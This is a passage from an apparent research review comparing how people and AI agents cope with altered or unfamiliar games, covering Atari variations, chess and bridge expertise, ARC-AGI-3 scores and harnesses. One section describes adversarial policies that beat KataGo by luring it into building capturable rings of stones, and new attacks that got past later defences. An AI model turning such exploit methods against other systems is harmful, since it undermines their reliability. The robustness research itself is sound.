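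The plan should also fix how the researchers choose the variations, to avoid the Atari study's bias towards those on which agents had already lost points. A laboratory could draw variations at random from HackAtari's list, or choose them using one set of agents and then test another. It should also not rely on its own sense of what is easy. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows in a case study how a human point of view can bias the interpretation of such comparisons. Designers can also misjudge people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026), 117 people answered questions from nine AI benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgment. They agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average, and on one benchmark they agreed less often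 than chance.

Reports of human baselines often omit basic details. Cowley and colleagues found claims of better-than-human performance based on a single human annotator, and others made without reporting the number of people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems on chemistry and biology, has a checklist that would also suit games. It covers the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, their scores, the conditions and resources they had, and every difference between their test and the AI system's. Researchers who have no human baseline must explain why.

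### A protocol

The following study would cost more than the one in 2025 but is within reach of a university laboratory.

1. Choose six games and draw two or three variations of each at random. Try them on a few people who will not take part in the main study, drop any that are broken or unplayable, and draw one of the rest for each game. Publish the plan, with the loss that would count as important.

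2. Recruit 240 people per game and assign them at random to three groups of 80. If 20% drop out or meet an exclusion rule, 64 remain in each. Everyone practises the original for 15 minutes and then plays it for a score for another 15.

3. In the last 15 minutes, one group plays the original again. The second group plays the variation without being told what is different, and the third plays it after reading a one-sentence description of the change. All three groups know from the start that the game may change. With the Atari study's rates of pay, the 1,440 participants would cost at most £14,400, plus the recruitment website's fees.

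4. Train ten agents per game by each method, with a delay of 12 frames between screen and action. Save copies during training, so that some match the people's practice scores. PPO took four to six hours per agent in the Atari study, so ten agents for each of six games need at most 360 hours on a graphics processor.

5. Test every agent with its weights frozen, on the original and on the variation, under the people's time limit. Then let one copy learn on the variation for 15 minutes of play and another on the original for the same time. Let the first copy carry on until it regains its old score or reaches a limit set in the plan.

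6. Train ten new agents on each variation from scratch and measure random play in both versions. The new agents show whether the method can learn the altered game at all.

7. Compare the frozen agents with the first games of the uninformed group, and the learning agents with that group's full 15 minutes. In both cases subtract the change in the matching control, which for people means the group that replayed the original.

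8. For one of the games, pay 34 newcomers to practise the original for 20 hours each before they meet the variation. This adds about £5,800 and gives the study a group of people whose scores have had time to level off.

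## When does an altered environment hurt people more than agents?

Most of what people already know about games still applied in the altered Atari games. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo, for example, doesn't change how the ladders look. If an experimenter redraws the ladders instead, people's performance can drop more than an agent's. People who have practised a task for years may also come to depend on its usual form, so some of the difference between casual players and heavily trained agents could come from how long each has practised.

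### A game in which nothing looks like itself

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had 40 people play a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess. The players had no instructions, but they could easily guess the goal and the dangers from the pictures. They finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. Another 40 people played the same game with new textures that removed these clues, and took about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning agent needed about 4 million inputs on either version. The new textures made the game harder for people but not for the agent, although the agent still needed about 600 times as many inputs as people did on the redrawn game.

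For their main experiment, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They made several versions, each removing some of the *priors*, or existing knowledge, that players bring to a new game. A different group of 120 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, played each version without being told the goal.

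| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something else (enemies like coins, ladders like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
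| Objects are plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

Only the pictures changed, except in the version with unusual ladders. Of two further versions, one turned the whole game on its side, so that things fell sideways, and the other reversed the arrow keys. People took close to 3 minutes on each, less than on any of the redrawn versions.

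Misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 did. People evidently use an object's appearance to guess what it does. That usually works, but a game's rules, not its pictures, determine whether a spike is deadly. In this sense, people also rely on shortcuts, learned from many games and from life outside them.

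In the version without visual clues, people's paths looked almost random. Many gave up, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. If the 20-minute average covers only those who finished, it understates how hard this version was.

The larger game was too difficult for the learning agents of the time, so the researchers redrew a smaller one. Its only reward came at the end, so they used an algorithm that also rewards the agent for curiosity. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* reports no significant change in the agent's learning time when objects became plain blocks, when decoys hid them, or when empty space was disguised. But the agent needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which looks for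 the same visual patterns everywhere on the screen and so has a built-in tendency to treat things that look alike as alike.

These averages cover only five training runs per version, all successful, so a version that made more runs fail could still show the same average.

The agent in the 2018 experiment trained from scratch on each version of the game, so the experiment measured how fast it learned, not how well a policy trained on the original game worked zero-shot on a redrawn one. In a zero-shot test, redrawing the game could easily hurt the agent more than people. For example, when the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, trained agents lost most of their score, while people's scores did not drop. Each person in the 2018 experiment also played only one version, but the redrawn game departed from their years of experience with objects and often with other games, whereas the agent had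 no such experience.

Prior knowledge can also make people score lower than an agent that has none. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. But the players had no reason to suspect hidden rewards, and might have explored more if they had seen a score.

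### Rules that people notice and agents miss

An experimenter can also change the kind of pattern a task contains without changing the pictures. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues did this with a 7 × 7 grid of tiles in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020). One tile starts red and the rest start white. Clicking a white tile reveals whether it is red or blue, and the aim is to reveal all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible.

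On half of the boards, the red tiles followed a simple rule, forming a chain (a straight line), a tree (branches at right angles) or a loop (square blocks). The other boards were generated without these rules, but they had about as many red tiles, and neighbouring tiles matched about as often. To make them, the researchers trained a network on the rule-based boards to predict the colour of a hidden tile from the other 48. They then filled each new board at random and made 20 passes over it, hiding one tile at a time and recolouring it red with the probability that the network gave.

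Separate agents trained for a million episodes on either rule-based or matched boards, then played new boards of the same kind. Twenty-five people played 24 boards of one kind, and another 25 played the other kind, all without training. People revealed fewer blue tiles on the rule-based boards than on the matched ones, while agents revealed fewer on the matched boards.

People still beat the standard agent on both kinds of board. Kumar and colleagues also tested an agent with a convolutional layer, which made it easier to use the fact that red tiles tend to be next to each other. This agent beat people on the matched boards but lost to them on the rule-based ones.

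How the players progressed through a board suggests why. On rule-based boards, people found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half than in the first, as expected if they worked out the shape and then completed it. The standard agent's rate fell. On the matched boards, the agent's rate rose and people's didn't.

Later experiments found the same contrast. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) tested several kinds of abstract rule. If the groups were of equal size, its statistics imply that people did better on the rule-based boards by about 1.0 standard deviation, and agents did better on the matched boards by about 0.6. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) used boards that came either from people's expectations about what a grid should look like or from a machine's imitation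 of those expectations. People and the agent again did better on opposite kinds.

In the 2020 experiment, as in the platform game, the agents had trained on the kind of board they faced in the test. The results show which patterns people and agents each tend to pick up, and suggest that breaking a simple rule while preserving the statistics would hurt people more. Confirming this would require training an agent on rule-based boards and testing it on matched ones.

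### Experts under new rules

People who have practised one task for years are the closest human equivalent of an agent trained on one game. *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes an experiment by Frensch and Sternberg (1989) in which experts and novices at the card game bridge played against a computer under altered rules. Changes to how the game looked hurt the novices more, while changes to its deeper structure hurt the experts more. According to *Expertise as mental set*, the version that experts found harder to adapt to had a new procedure for bidding, the stage where players commit to winning a certain number of rounds.

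The experts' performance dropped more than the novices', but they still played the modified game better. The same was true of IMPALA compared with casual players in Breakout. Bilalić and colleagues also object to calling the experts' larger drop inflexibility, arguing that changing the rules creates a new game in which bridge experts are not experts. One could defend an Atari agent in the same way, but the defence is weaker if the change only removes obstacles, because the rest of the game requires the same skills.

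Experiments on memory for chess positions change the positions without changing the rules. In the standard test, players see a board for a few seconds and then reconstruct it. Strong players do this much better than weak ones when the position comes from a real game. They generally keep a much smaller advantage when the pieces stand on random squares, according to *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, which reviewed experiments that showed the board for 3 to 10 seconds. Textbooks had long reported that the advantage vanishes. Like the bridge experts, strong players lose a larger share of their score than weaker players but stay ahead. A meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet (2017) found an advantage for random material among experts in other fields too. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains that even a random board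 contains a few small groups of pieces that an expert recognises.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

In the *Einstellung effect*, a familiar method keeps people from noticing a better one. Bilalić and colleagues recount the classic demonstration, in which Luchins (1942) gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. In the next two puzzles a shorter method also worked, but over 80% of people kept using the long one. Only the shorter method solved the puzzle after that, and 64% of people failed it, compared with 5% of a control group who had not practised the long method.

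Bilalić and colleagues tested the effect in experts by showing chess players a position with two winning sequences. One was a famous five-move pattern that most club players know, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that only the three-move win remained. Weaker players saw only this second position. The table gives the share of players who found the three-move win.

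| Players (number) | Skill, in standard deviations above average | Both wins possible | Only the three-move win possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (8) | 0 | not tested | 0% |

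Masters did about as well with the familiar win on the board as Class B players did without it. The familiar win thus lowered their performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, or 600 chess rating points. A player rated 600 points below an opponent would expect to take only about 3% of the points in a match.

The groups were small, but a second experiment with 36 other experts gave a similar result. On average over four positions, 92% of grandmasters and international masters, 69% of masters and 35% of candidate masters found the best move. Players three standard deviations weaker than each of these groups, who saw the positions without the familiar solution, scored 91%, 66% and 47% respectively.

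These experts failed under different conditions from the Atari agents. They failed while their old method still worked, and they recovered when the experimenters took it away. A candidate master who missed the three-move win, for example, had still found a forced win. In Kangaroo and Seaquest, the agents' performance collapsed when the experimenters took away their main source of points.

### How much of the difference is practice?

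In the Atari study, the agents had practised for the equivalent of 39 days and the people for about half an hour, though some people may have memorised a route in Ms. Pac-Man even in that time. If long practice makes any player depend on a game's details, comparing novices with highly trained agents partly measures the difference in practice time.

The bridge experiment supports this concern, at least for deep changes. The chess results suggest the opposite, because the most skilled players were the least affected. Ratings measure skill, not hours of practice, but all grandmasters have practised for years. The results may differ because the variety of practice matters more than the amount. Chess players practise on thousands of different positions, while an agent in Pong practises against one opponent that always follows the ball.

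Giving people and agents equal hours of practice wouldn't make the comparison fair, because an Atari agent would still play almost at random after half an hour. Even the less trained agents in the 2024 pilot, which also lost points, had practised for about 46 hours. People also brought a great deal of experience from outside the game, which the agents lacked, and the redrawn platform game shows that this experience helps. A fairer comparison would match players by skill, or train people for much longer, as described in the previous section.

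Practice probably doesn't explain the whole difference between people and agents. Bridge experts still beat novices under new rules, and chess masters still remember more of a random board than weak players do. But several Atari agents that had far outscored casual players in Kangaroo scored zero when the monkeys were removed. No expert in the human studies fell to the level of someone acting at random.

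### Do experts recover quickly?

Another defence of the Atari comparison is that even if experts stumble at first, they usually recover within a few attempts, whereas a frozen agent will keep making the same mistake.

The chess players recovered quickly once the familiar win was removed. International masters needed an average of 23 seconds to find the other, faster win, masters 44 seconds and candidate masters 120 seconds. Bilalic and McLeod (2014) report that players who had insisted that no faster win existed then found it easily, and were shocked to hear that it had been there all along. But the players had just studied an almost identical board, which may have helped. The familiar win was also no longer available, so the result does not show that experts can overcome a habit while it still seems to work.

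In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested 12 specialists in one chess opening. The players first saw a position where a standard plan was right, then one where a small change made it wrong. The last position kept that change but added others that made the plan right again. Given ten minutes, four of the five grandmasters found the plan in the last position, and all seven of the other players failed.

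Experts outside games can have similar trouble. *Expertise as mental set* cites a finding that experienced accountants were less likely than novices to apply a tax rule they had just read about. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* describes three experiments, possibly from the same research, in which new tax rules lowered practitioners' performance while students learned quickly and improved.

Whether experts recover probably depends on whether they can tell that something is wrong. Bilalić and colleagues note that people often spot and correct a bad habit when their performance suffers, but a chess player who has found a good win gets no sign that a better one exists. Players of an altered video game can usually tell at once that something is wrong, because they stop scoring points. Quick recovery is therefore plausible for expert Atari players, but the chess and tax results do not establish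 it or support a figure such as "a few attempts".

The other half of the reply, that frozen agents cannot recover, is true of an agent like DQN, which chooses each action from the last four screens alone, but not of every frozen agent. The agents in the tile game had memory that carried information from one click to the next, and on the matched boards they found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half of a board even though their weights stayed fixed. An agent with such memory could in principle notice that its usual moves no longer earn points and try something else, if its training had rewarded this kind of adjustment.

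## Do people keep their advantage in other tasks and against newer agents?

Like the Atari agents, a Go program stronger than any human professional has a weakness that people don't share. It loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Newer agents built on language models have become much better at games they have never seen. On one set of such games, the best official score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, and the September model reached 99.9% with different supporting software. But these agents had no original version of the game to get used to, so their scores, unlike the Atari results, don't measure how well an agent handles changes to a game it knows.

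### A weak opponent that beats a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues changed KataGo's opponent but not the rules in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took.

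This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, though it is not good at Go in general. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

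People do well against the same opponent, which wins 97% of its games against KataGo. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it. On a public Go server, the opponent played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The people on the server were not a controlled sample, but the gap between its rank there and its win rate against KataGo is too large for that to matter much.

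Longer search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. At 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Another of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong bot based on KataGo.

Wang and colleagues had a program search for KataGo's weaknesses over a huge number of games. People cannot be tested this way because they would get tired, learn from their losses or leave, so the comparison is uneven in this respect. An opponent trained for years against one human player who never learned might find strange weaknesses too. The result shows that people do not share this particular weakness, and that an agent can have it and still get a very high average score.

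### What happened when KataGo practised against the trick

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original opponent almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the improved KataGo, and the retrained opponent won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 search steps per move with a slight variation of the same trick.

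KataGo could still be beaten after more training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new opponent used a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones, and beat KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games at 512 search steps per move. Another opponent again used a ring of stones and won 56% of games against a stronger network from May 2024, even at 65,536 search steps.

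*Beyond the Board* (2024) summarises two other defences the researchers tried. One trained KataGo against a series of opponents that kept adapting to it, and the other replaced its convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. New attacks got past every defence, but finding them took more computing power than finding the attack on the original KataGo.

Training on a known weakness therefore protected KataGo much better against one opponent than against the next. An Atari agent that practised against the frozen Pong opponent might likewise learn to handle that variation but still fail on another.

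### A new game is different from a changed one

KataGo's opponents changed a game it had already been trained to play. Many recent tests instead give an agent a game it has never played. Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs, can illustrate the difference.

A new level of Angry Birds rearranges the blocks and pigs, but birds and blocks behave as before. According to *Hi-Phy* (2021), programs had competed on new levels since 2013, and none had outperformed people in the human-versus-machine contests that followed each competition. *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2021) sorts levels by 15 physical scenarios. It withholds the objects' exact positions, mass and friction because a player in the real world could not observe them directly.

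*NovPhy* (2023) adds novelties to Angry Birds, including characters that help or hinder the player. Someone who knows the ordinary game may have expectations that no longer hold. The setup resembles the altered Atari games, and the natural measure is how much each player's score changes from the ordinary game.

A completely new game has no earlier score to compare with. It tests how well a player can work out the rules and goal, and how much useful knowledge the player brings from elsewhere. A changed game also tests whether the player can drop a habit that used to work. The chess masters who missed a quick win because they saw a familiar one could presumably have learned a new board game easily.

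### How people set the standard for ARC-AGI-3

The best-known recent test using unfamiliar games comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

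To choose the games, the foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people independently completed all of its levels on their first attempt.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule. It means that some ordinary people can solve each game, but 100% is not the average human success rate. Six or more people solved many of the games, while eight of the ten who tried may have failed to solve others. The selection is still reasonable for testing whether machines can do what people can.

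The score rewards players who need few actions. For each level that an agent completes, the basic formula is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number taken by a human reference player. This player is the middle one among those who completed the level or, if their number is even, the one of the middle two who needed more actions. An agent that needs 100 actions where the reference player needed 10 scores 1% on that level. Unfinished levels score 0, and later levels count for more.

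People who gave up on a level don't affect h, so a score of 100% on a hard level means playing better than the typical visitor to the testing centre.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. The foundation stops an agent once it has used about five times the human number of actions, so any level completed within that limit earns at least about 4% (1/5 squared). With a total of 0.50%, the model must have left most levels unfinished.

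Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports the view of Julian Togelius and his colleagues that when a language model meets a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". This view soon became out of date for games of this kind. In July the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September it reported two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. All three scores are from games the foundation keeps private.

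The two September scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. A language model only takes in text or images and produces a reply, so the harness determines how each screen is presented, how much of the game's history is included, whether the model can keep notes, and which tools it can use. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's *context*, the material it can consider at one time.

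One screen of these games, written out as text, takes up about 4,000 tokens, the units in which language models process text. A model with room for 200,000 tokens in its context could hold at most 50 such screens, and a long game has many more. The model therefore has to drop or summarise some of them, and if it loses the record of what a button did, it may have to find out again.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies, but it does not mean that GPT-6 Astra solved 62.7% of the games. An agent would get about that score if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the reference player, or if it matched the reference player on levels worth 62.7% of the total and failed the rest.

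### How much of the score comes from the harness?

In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and changed the harness one step at a time. They used the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Each row of the table adds something to the row above.

| What the harness provides | Score |
|---|---|
| Official set-up, with each screen written out as text | 13.33 |
| Screens shown as images instead | 47.32 |
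| More actions and more time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when it gets too long | 65.82 |
| Two files for notes, and advice to build up a model of the game | 70.05 |
| Every past screen stored for the model to look at again | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.00 |

With the full harness, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 40.68 to a perfect 100. It finished all 25 games in 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human reference.

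These scores need some caution because people who build harnesses can study the public games first, and those games are easier than the private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard. In its own tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a public game, but left it at 0% on another game.

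VISTA seems less tailored to particular games, because Han and colleagues also got large improvements on three other benchmarks with few changes. GPT-6 Astra's two scores show that the harness can also make a large difference on private games.

Giving the model images and a continuous memory seems fair in a comparison with people, because everyone at the testing centre could see the screen and remember the previous level. A perfect archive of every past screen exceeds human memory. Hints about how to solve this type of game would be unfair, since the human players had none. The score of 13.33 therefore understated what the model could do in conditions closer to a person's, though it is hard to say by how much.

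### Other unfamiliar games, and firmer or weaker human references

Two further benchmarks, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) and *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), use text games, which avoids most of the difficulty of reading a screen. Both hide the rules, and some rules in *Learn2Play Bench* are deliberately perverse. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Han and colleagues also tested their harness on GameWorld and AI GameStore, two collections of browser games.

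| Benchmark | Human reference | A leading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learn2Play Bench, 20 text games | 21 to 30 students per game, with a best score of 43.6 on average and 84.3 for the top student in each game | 81.8 (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) |
| DiG-bench, 70 text games | At least one person beat each game on a first attempt | 50 games beaten (Claude Opus 5) |
| GameWorld, 34 browser games | Novice players | Above the novices (GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA) |
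| AI GameStore, 10 browser games | The median player | Above the median (GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA) |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top students scored higher than any agent, but they picked the top student separately for each game, after seeing the results. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 25 people will on average score about two standard deviations above the mean. Each agent's figure averages its best scores from three trials, so the agents did not benefit from the same selection.

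The average student, a better reference for ordinary people, scored lower than every agent tested except GPT-5 Mini in a general-purpose harness called OpenCode. Several agents had the advantage of being able to write programs to work out a game's hidden rules, while the students were not allowed to use code. Some students also stopped experimenting in later rounds. Even so, the benchmark gives little support to the idea that people in general are better than current agents at learning unfamiliar text games.

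The top three students in each game varied their actions more from one round to the next than six agent set-ups based on Claude Opus 5 did. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. This difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 39 drops among the students and 238 among the agents.

The human reference in DiG-bench is weaker. Battleday and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts and puzzle-solving communities, and used their attempts only to confirm that each game could be beaten. Some attempts lasted more than an hour. Different people may have beaten different games, so perhaps no single person would have beaten as many as Claude Opus 5 did. The eight models tested on all the games beat 57 between them, which is more comparable to the 70 that people beat between them.

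DiG-bench is more informative about why agents fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games when it had to discover the rules and 69 when Battleday and colleagues told it the rules, so it could evidently carry out a plan once it knew how a game worked. The researchers also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into short lines of text, and Gemini beat all five in about as many steps as people took. It had scored only 0.40% on the official version of ARC-AGI-3. The translation may have helped by leaving out irrelevant detail, and five games are very few, but the result fits Han and colleagues' finding that the form of the input matters a great deal.

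### What the new scores imply for the Atari finding

Each agent in the Atari study learned a single game from scratch. A language model starts a new game with broad knowledge and can use the record of its earlier moves to change its approach. Its weights stay frozen while it plays, so language-model agents are much stronger evidence than the tile game described earlier that a frozen network can adapt during a game.

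The newer scores come from a different kind of system, so they don't weaken the finding that Atari policies collapsed when their games became easier. They do limit how far that finding extends. At least for turn-based games with simple graphics or text, one can no longer reasonably conclude from the Atari results, as one might have in 2025, that artificial agents in general cannot work out an unfamiliar situation as people can.

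Togelius and his colleagues propose a harder test with faster and more open-ended games. One system would have to play each of the 100 most popular games in an app store after only as much practice as a person would need. Success at ARC-AGI-3 does not show that any current system could do this.

Tasks can also be more or less unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour codes for an earlier ARC benchmark although the prompt had not mentioned them, which suggests that the model was trained on many such puzzles. A company could also generate large numbers of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The type of game would then be familiar to the model, even though the private games themselves were new. The published scores cannot show how much, if any, of the rise since March came from such training.

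High scores on new games also don't show that an agent would cope with a changed version of a game it had mastered. Later ARC-AGI-3 levels introduce new elements, so an agent has to revise what it has learned to some extent, but the levels are designed to build on one another. An experiment closer to the Atari study would let an agent master one of the games, then change a rule it relied on, and test people with the same change.

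### Changing a task that the agent already knows

On the altered websites described earlier, language-model agents' scores fell by about half when some buttons needed a double click, while students still completed every task. Those agents used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than the top scorers on ARC-AGI-3, so newer agents may do better.

Learn2Play Bench includes ten games with a milder change, in which the characters, menus or layouts differ in every round but the rules stay the same. For comparison, Li and colleagues also had agents play an identical version ten times. The table shows the average number of points agents gained per round, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for the game.

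| Agent | Same version each time | Different version each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Three of these agents learned only about half as fast when the surface details changed. The change had little or no effect on the other three. GPT-5.6 Sol was in one group when it ran in OpenCode and in the other when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Each figure comes from about three trials per game, so the small differences may be noise.

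The game records include some familiar mistakes. In one game, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts. In several rounds, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, although the menu had changed and the king had already rejected dishes in that position. Claude Opus 5 worked out what the accepted dishes had in common by comparing them with the rejected ones, then applied that rule to new menus. GPT-5 Mini had learned a menu position instead of the king's tastes, much as a Pong agent can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

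The students played the games with changing details but not the identical versions, so it is unclear how much the changes slowed people down. Li and colleagues could turn this into a paired study by recruiting another group of students to play the identical versions.

People can make sense of altered rules before practicing with them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 121 games in the style of tic-tac-toe, with different board sizes, numbers of moves per turn and winning conditions. In one, getting three in a row loses the game. They asked 238 people to judge from the rules alone how likely each side was to win. For the 78 games where the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, that estimate accounted for 62% of the variation in people's average judgments.

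A simple model in which people imagine about six quick games and look only one move ahead fitted the judgments even better. This is evidence that people make good first guesses about altered rules. It does not measure how much a practised player's results would worsen, because the participants had not first trained on one standard version. The same 121 games would suit a paired study in which people and language-model agents practise one version and then switch to another.

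## What does a drop in score show about what an agent learned?

Blüml and colleagues conclude from tests on altered Atari games that agents rely on shortcuts, whichever algorithm trained them. A collapse in score does show that an agent's play depended on something the experimenters changed. That could be a misleading cue, like the opponent's paddle in Pong, or just the shade of grey a network uses to find the ball. The agent may also have faced a situation that never came up in training, or learned to pursue something its designers did not intend. Scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but follow-up experiments can, and researchers have run several.

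### The argument from a drop to a shortcut

Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent scores well on the original game and far worse on the variation.
2. The variation requires no skill that the original does not.
3. A player with the original's skills keeps its score on the variation, provided it can use those skills there.
4. The agent therefore lacks some of the original's skills.
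5. An agent that scores well on the original without those skills must be using a shortcut.

The drop in score is the best-supported finding, because it is far too large to be noise for most of the agents and games in the Atari study.

People mostly kept or improved their scores, which is the evidence that the variation requires no new skill. But people bring skills they did not learn from the game. Someone who has climbed ladders in other games will manage a version of Kangaroo that consists of climbing ladders, even if the original never rewarded them for it. A steady human score therefore shows that the variation is easy for people, but not that it needs only what the agent had reason to learn.

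A drop in score doesn't by itself show that the agent lacks the skills, because it may have a skill and be unable to use it. A tennis player with a good backhand will still lose if they can't see the ball. The last step of the argument also overlooks other ways to score well, such as memorising what to do in the situations that usually arise.

Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop in score hard to interpret. The table lists the main explanations for a drop and how an experimenter could tell them apart.

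| Explanation | Follow-up experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a shortcut | Change only the suspected cue, by degrees | The agent's errors follow the cue |
| Unfamiliar pixels broke its perception | Retrain only the first layers of the network, which process the image | The score recovers quickly |
| The situation never arose in training | Start the unaltered game from similar situations | The agent fails there too |
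| The reward never required the skill | Search recordings of the original game for the skill, then reward it directly | The agent never used the skill before but learns it now |
| The agent competently pursues another goal | Record where the agent goes | It reaches the wrong place without difficulty |

The explanations can overlap. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle because that was enough to win has used a shortcut, and its training also did little to make it learn anything else.

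### Changing one cue at a time

Testing a second variation can help identify what caused a drop in score. In Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, but it was 413 when only the blocks turned red. PPO can therefore play well with some unfamiliar images, including ones with a lot of red, so the drop came from the change to the paddle, the ball or both. i-DQN's score did fall when the blocks turned red, from 259 to 103, so the same alteration can affect one agent and not another.

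The next step would be to recolour the ball alone and then the paddle alone. If recolouring the ball is what lowers the score, "shortcut" is a poor description, because a player has to see the ball to return it and the network may simply be using its shade to find it. The opponent's paddle in Pong is different, because a player can return the ball without looking at that paddle.

Testing changes of different sizes can also help show what an agent learned. The table shows scores on Space Invaders when the shields stay put, move by one pixel or move by three.

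| Shields moved by | DQN | i-DQN | MDQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 4,173 | 3,225 | 6,183 | 1,406 | 11,514 |
| 1 pixel | 1,314 | 3,853 | 2,863 | 1,533 | 10,415 |
| 3 pixels | 475 | 1,037 | 820 | 1,158 | 8,252 |

DQN lost about 70% of its margin over random play when the shields were shifted by one pixel. i-DQN lost none of its margin at one pixel and about 70% at three. The confidence intervals are wide, but DQN evidently depended on the exact position of the shields.

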